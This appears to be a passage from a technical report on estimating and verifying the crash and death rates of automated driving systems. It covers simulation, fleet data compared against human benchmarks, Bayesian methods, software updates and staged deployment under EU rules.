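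The strongest reason to do this is that a manufacturer could no longer choose a base distribution that makes its ADS look safe. Two systems tested in the same traffic would also be easier to compare. Pooling would help with the rare cases that matter most. Estimating the shape of the tail in the X > 5 example took about 300,000 recorded cut-ins, which ten companies could supply by contributing 30,000 each.

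Companies may refuse to share their recordings, but the independent body might not have to publish them. EUROCONTROL obtained its radar data under non-disclosure agreements and used them to build a statistical model. Road data would require more work, because companies record different variables and their sensors miss different things. The body would need access to enough of the original recordings to check how each company identified and measured cut-ins.

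A mistake in a shared model could also affect every estimate based on it. The body could reduce this risk by commissioning two models, built by separate teams from separate data sources, and the authority could require an ADS to meet its criterion under both. The US and European risk ratios show how much such models can differ, even in a field with decades of experience.

Manufacturers might tune their software to the public model. Katz and colleagues describe how the developers of ACAS X repeatedly adjusted it over 15 months in response to simulation results. For road vehicles, the body could publish one model for development and withhold another, fitted to separate recordings, for approval tests.

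A national model may also fit a particular ODD poorly. Kochenderfer and colleagues warn that their encounter rate is an average over all altitudes, airspaces and times, so a more focused study may need its own estimate. They also advise caution in applying the model to drones, because the recordings contain few or none. The same caution applies to a road model based on human traffic. The manufacturer should have to show that the common model fits its ODD, and the authority should be able to require local data if it does not.

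Motorway cut-ins would be a reasonable place to start. They involve few vehicles and happen often enough to record in large numbers, and the EU rules already include a set test for them. A shared model of cut-ins would leave out most of the dangers an ADS meets, but it would let authorities find out whether separate teams can agree on a crash probability before they attempt the same for city driving.

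## Checking the estimate against driving on real roads

A simulated crash rate can be tested once the vehicles drive on public roads. At 3 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, about 30 crashes would be expected in 10 million miles, and the count would fall between 20 and 41 in about 95% of cases. If 30 crashes were observed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected count would be about 20 to 43, so the real rate could still be a third lower or 43% higher than the simulated one.

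This check would quickly reveal a large error in the simulated rate, but usually not a small one. The count would exceed 41 about 99% of the time if the real rate were twice the simulated one, but only 18% of the time if it were 20% higher. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would cover the 10 million miles in 11 days.

Death rates take far longer to check. Driving ten million miles at that speed takes 400,000 hours. An ADS with the EU's indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would be involved in an expected 0.04 deaths in that time. Even if the real rate were ten times higher, there would be a 67% chance that nobody died. The same fleet would need 23 years to reach 30 expected deaths.

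The manufacturer should give the authority its prediction, including its margin for model error, before the vehicles start driving. A wide margin makes the prediction hard to refute. If the manufacturer claims only that its simulator is accurate to within a factor of two, any count from 8 to 76 would be consistent with that claim.

### Fleet data and human benchmarks

The manufacturer also has to specify which crashes its prediction covers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's researchers examined 736 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. At that ratio, a manufacturer that predicted police-reportable crashes but then counted all crashes, however minor, would seem to have underestimated its crash rate by a factor of about 4.5.

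Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but the other companies in the study do not, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. The table combines that result with Waymo's own figures for 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The last two columns were calculated from the published differences.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Reduction |
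|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash (IIHS, about 50 million miles) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 64 | 68% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | About 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | About 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | About 3 | 95% |

The last row is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if chance is the only source of error, the reduction could be anywhere between 85% and 99%. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

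Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries. Correcting for underreporting hardly matters when the difference is this large, but it could determine whether an ADS that is 10% safer than human drivers appears safer.

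A subtler mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. Police in the United States recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet operator counts each of its own crashed vehicles, so its rate is comparable to the second figure. The difference may help explain why the Michigan group's human benchmark rose from 1.86 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile between two reports, since the lower figure is almost exactly the national crash rate.

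Location affects the human crash rate even more. In the areas where Waymo drives, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore weights the human rate by where its cars drive. It does not adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Its comparison also leaves out motorways.

Benchmarks for special groups of drivers are harder to build, and a benchmark crash rate that is too high makes any ADS look safer. The robotaxi company Cruise compared its first million miles with human ride-hail driving in San Francisco, for which researchers had estimated one crash per 15,414 miles, or 65 per million. This is 16 times the human rate in the IIHS study, presumably in part because it includes minor contacts. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises the researchers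 for finding a "high confidence" rate in one small area and then using a higher one for the whole city.

Waymo's closest equivalent to the UN's competent and careful driver is a model of a sober driver who is watching the road. Waymo compares its system with this model in individual conflicts, but it has no crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road.

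### Minor crashes and near misses

Since deaths are too rare to count, an authority might use milder crashes to predict them. The usual conversion applies human drivers' share of serious crashes to the ADS, and Waymo's figures show why this is unreliable. For human drivers, 5.7% of injury crashes in the benchmark involve a serious injury or death. Applying that share to Waymo's 183 injury crashes gives about ten serious ones, but there were about three. The conversion overstated the danger here, but it would understate the danger of an ADS that avoided minor collisions and hit pedestrians at full speed.

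The mix of crash types explains some of the difference. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes, which made up almost half of its total. A manufacturer should therefore predict each type separately. If a simulator predicted the right total but too many front-to-rear crashes and too few pedestrian crashes, it would still give the wrong death rate.

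Near misses are more frequent than any kind of crash. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compares hard braking by human drivers with police-reported crashes on stretches of road in Virginia and California. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many stretches as reported crashes did. In both states, stretches with more hard braking had more crashes, even after the researchers allowed for factors such as road type and ramps.

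The relationship between hard braking and crashes was about ten times as strong in Virginia as in California. If the regression uses natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking was associated with 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. An authority could use hard braking to find dangerous roads within a state, but a factor for converting hard braking to crashes in Virginia would be badly wrong in California. *Simulating the Unseen* similarly concludes that near-miss measures in general are reliable for ranking severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk.

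An ADS may also brake for different reasons than people do. In the competency tests by Liu and colleagues, Autoware.Universe overreacted in 81% of cut-ins but still passed the cut-in test. It also hit pedestrians, and counting overreactions would have drawn attention away from those collisions.

Near misses are better suited to testing the simulator than to replacing the crash count. In the X > 5 example, suppose a near miss occurs when the hazard X is above 3. The simulator predicts 135 near misses in 100,000 encounters. If the real standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, there will be about 320, and engineers will know that the simulator is wrong long before the first crash. A count close to 135 would be weaker evidence that the simulator is right, since it could still be wrong about values above 5.

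### Simulated rates compared with observed ones

The Michigan group's simulation matched the human crash rate after calibration. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that few simulators produce even the right order of magnitude for crash rates directly from recorded driving. They report that one earlier simulator reached realistic rates only after its developers scaled down its collisions by several orders of magnitude.

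Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the average and standard deviation of a vehicle's next acceleration, then studied how far real accelerations were from the prediction. A Gaussian distribution underestimated the frequency of deviations larger than five standard deviations by a factor of about 71,000 on average. A power law, which has a heavier tail, came within about 12%. With the power law, their simulator produced crash rates consistent with real statistics for both human-driven and automated vehicles, without any later correction.

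The comparison with the Gaussian is probably too harsh. If that Gaussian had a standard deviation of 1, a factor of 71,000 means about 4% of real deviations exceeded five predicted standard deviations. No distribution can have more than 4% of its values beyond five of its own standard deviations from its mean, so the standard deviations the network predicted were probably too small. The match with real crash rates is more important, but those statistics already existed. A stricter test would predict the crash rate of a particular ADS before it enters service.

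### The Michigan track tests

Liu and colleagues also ran tests on the real Mcity track. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software version 12.5.5 faced a left-turning dummy car in five cases and a dummy child crossing the road in another five. Flat robotic platforms moved the dummies, and the Tesla relied on its own sensors. It avoided a collision in all ten cases. Even if the cases had been a random sample, ten passes would show only that the failure rate was below 26%, with 95% confidence.

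For the Driving Intelligence Test, the group drove a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware.Universe around an otherwise empty track. Computers simulated traffic and sent the virtual cars' positions directly to the driving software. In one case, a virtual car ran a red light and the Lincoln braked too late to avoid it. Liu and colleagues describe the crashes as consistent with those in the simulation, but they do not report how many laps they drove or how many ended in a crash.

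This set-up tests the real car's brakes and steering. It cannot show whether the simulated traffic is realistic, because both tests used the same traffic model. It also cannot show whether the cameras would have seen the other car. The simulations bypassed perception too, so the estimate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile leaves out crashes caused by missed or misjudged objects.

The method could still provide a useful check with little driving, because dangerous events are common in the modified traffic. If 20% of simulated laps end in a crash, a hundred laps on the track should produce about 20 crashes. A count of 40 would show that the simulated car performs much better than the real one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) calls the result "false confidence", and notes that a simulator can also report failures that do not happen in reality. Comparing outcomes lap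 by lap would reveal both kinds of error.

### Combining simulation with road miles

Bayesian statistics can combine a simulated estimate with data from road driving. The authority starts with a prior distribution for its belief about the crash rate before any driving. A gamma distribution with shape *a* and rate *b* is convenient because its mean is *a*/*b* and its relative standard deviation is 1/√*a*. After *k* crashes in *T* miles, the updated distribution is also gamma, with shape *a* + *k* and rate *b* + *T*. The prior therefore has the same influence as *a* crashes in *b* miles of driving.

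Suppose the simulation gives 3 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile with a sampling error of 10%, and the fleet then has 45 crashes in 10 million miles. If the authority ignores model error, a is 100, and the simulation counts as much as 33 million miles of real driving. If the authority believes model error could easily make the estimate 50% too high or too low, a is only 4.

| Treatment of the simulation | Equivalent road miles | Combined crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
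|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error of 10% only | 33 million | 3.3 | 2.8 to 3.9 |
| Total error of 50% | 1.3 million | 4.3 | 3.2 to 5.6 |
| Not used | 0 | 4.5 | 3.3 to 6.0 |

In the first row, the ADS appears safer than human drivers, who had 4.06 crashes per million miles in the IIHS study. The second row is inconclusive. The first row is hard to defend because 45 crashes would already have failed the prediction check. An authority should run that check before combining the two sources, since averaging can hide a disagreement between them.

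For deaths, the outcome depends almost entirely on the discount. Suppose the simulation gives 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and nobody dies in the fleet's 400,000 hours. With a total error of 50%, the rate is below 0.97 × 10⁻⁷ with 95% probability, which just meets the EU's indicative criterion. With a total error of 100%, the bound is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the ADS fails the criterion. The road hours change either bound by at most about 2%.

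### Conservative Bayesian inference

A gamma prior assigns a probability to every possible crash rate, including many about which nobody has any evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* uses, asks for much less. An assessor might state only a confidence θ that the rate is at most some engineering target ε. The method then finds the least favourable prior that agrees with this statement. To support a claim that the rate is at most p, where p is above ε, the worst case puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After T miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is at least

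θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)).

Suppose the claim is that an ADS has a death rate no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the target is a tenth of that rate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the ADS meets the target needs 76 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence in the claim. An assessor who starts out 50% confident needs 300 million miles, more than the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated without a prior. A validated simulation could justify greater initial confidence, but the authority would have to judge the validation first.

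In this version, a single death would reduce the confidence to zero. The least favourable prior would then put θ at a rate of zero, which the death would rule out. Assessors can avoid this by also stating the lowest rate they consider achievable.

A safety estimate can be too optimistic even when part of the calculation is conservative. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that this can happen with naive attempts at conservative assessment. It also rejects safety claims based on the falling rate at which test drivers take over from the ADS. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a similar problem with records that lack detail. If a log records that a safety monitor failed, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger, even a calculation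 meant to be conservative can make the software look safer than it is.

### Software updates

All these calculations assume that the ADS stays the same, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for some road testing of every new version. Waymo combines the miles of all its releases because each release alone has too few for reliable comparisons. The combined miles are reasonable for measuring the effect of the service so far, but they are weaker evidence about the next release, which Waymo assesses separately before deployment.

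Suppose a release stays on the road for a month and covers 12 million miles. At Waymo's overall rates, it would average about eight injury crashes and 0.13 serious ones. If an update doubled the injury crash rate, a test at the usual 95% level would detect the change about 63% of the time. A doubling of the serious crash rate would almost certainly go unnoticed before the next release.

Evidence from earlier driving can still have some value after conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, extended CBI to an unchanged vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones. Their confidence levels may be slightly too high. For 200 summer scenarios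 and no winter ones, they give a worst-case confidence of 84.4%, but the formula above gives 82.7% with a prior that meets all their conditions.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Updates are harder to assess because they can remove one kind of crash and introduce another. Simulation may be more useful for updates than for the first approval. Engineers could run the old and new versions through the same episodes, as the TCAS researchers did, and multiply the old version's observed crash rate by the ratio of the new version's simulated rate to the old version's. Errors shared by the two simulated rates would cancel in the ratio, as with a reference driver, but the estimate would still omit any new kind of crash that the simulator cannot reproduce.

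### Reporting after approval

Under Annex III of the EU rules, manufacturers must already demonstrate each year that "no inconsistencies are detected" in an approved ADS's record on the road compared with the safety performance assessed before market introduction. They must also notify the authorities without delay of any critical occurrence, which includes a collision that leads to an injury needing medical assistance or an airbag deployment. They have one month to report certain other problems that they need to remedy. The 2026 amendment leaves these duties unchanged.

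The European Commission does not define what counts as an inconsistency. If the only prediction is a death rate, data from a small fleet will almost never reveal one. A hundred vehicles that each drive 2,000 hours a year would have an 82% chance of no deaths in a year even if their death rate were ten times the indicative rate. Predicting the rates of injury crashes and airbag deployments as well would make the annual report a much stronger test.

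The annual figures must be rates per hour or per kilometre, so European authorities will have the mileage information that IIHS lacked for most US companies. However, the Commission expects the data to be combined by vehicle type, which could hide a bad software release among several good ones. Authorities may request the supporting data and could ask for a breakdown by software version. They may also need to ask for data on near misses, because the definition of a non-critical occurrence covers emergency manoeuvres that prevent a collision, but the list of occurrences to report does not name them.

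### Unresolved risk and staged deployment

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, objects to relying on evidence gathered after approval. He argues that the EU rules leave the risks unresolved at type approval. In his view, on-road testing and surveillance after sale remove the boundary between testing and deployment and make the public subjects in a "continuously extended laboratory".

Neither test driving nor simulation can fully establish the rate of deaths before approval. Part of the remaining risk falls on other road users, who have not agreed to take part in a test.

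*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) accepts the same premise but draws a different conclusion. Developers can resolve the uncertainty only by deploying, but the uncertainty is too great to justify deployment with high confidence. The paper proposes requiring sound engineering, validation and a good safety culture before deployment, and feedback from the road afterwards. Waymo adds that delay also causes harm, citing a RAND study in which deploying vehicles early, when they were only slightly safer than human drivers, prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That argument holds only if the vehicles are safer than human drivers, which is uncertain.

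Deploying in stages limits the harm if the estimate is wrong. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a method by Bishop and colleagues that uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to calculate a lower bound on the chance of driving a limited further distance without a failure. The fleet drives that distance, and if no failure occurs, the stronger record supports a longer distance in the next stage.

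Suppose an ADS has 3 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per mile and 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, both ten times the predicted rates. In a first stage, 100 vehicles drive day and night for a month at an average of 25 miles per hour. They would have about 55 crashes instead of the predicted 5.5, and the expected number of deaths would be 0.07. If 1,500 vehicles ran for a year before anyone compared the actual and predicted rates, about 13 people would die.

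The EU's small-series limit restricts the size of the fleet but does not tie its growth to its driving record. A staged approval would require the authority and the manufacturer to agree beforehand on the predicted crash count for each stage, the count that would stop expansion, and how much of the record carries over after a software update. Staging would not answer Eriksson's objection about consent, but it would limit how many people a wrong estimate could harm.
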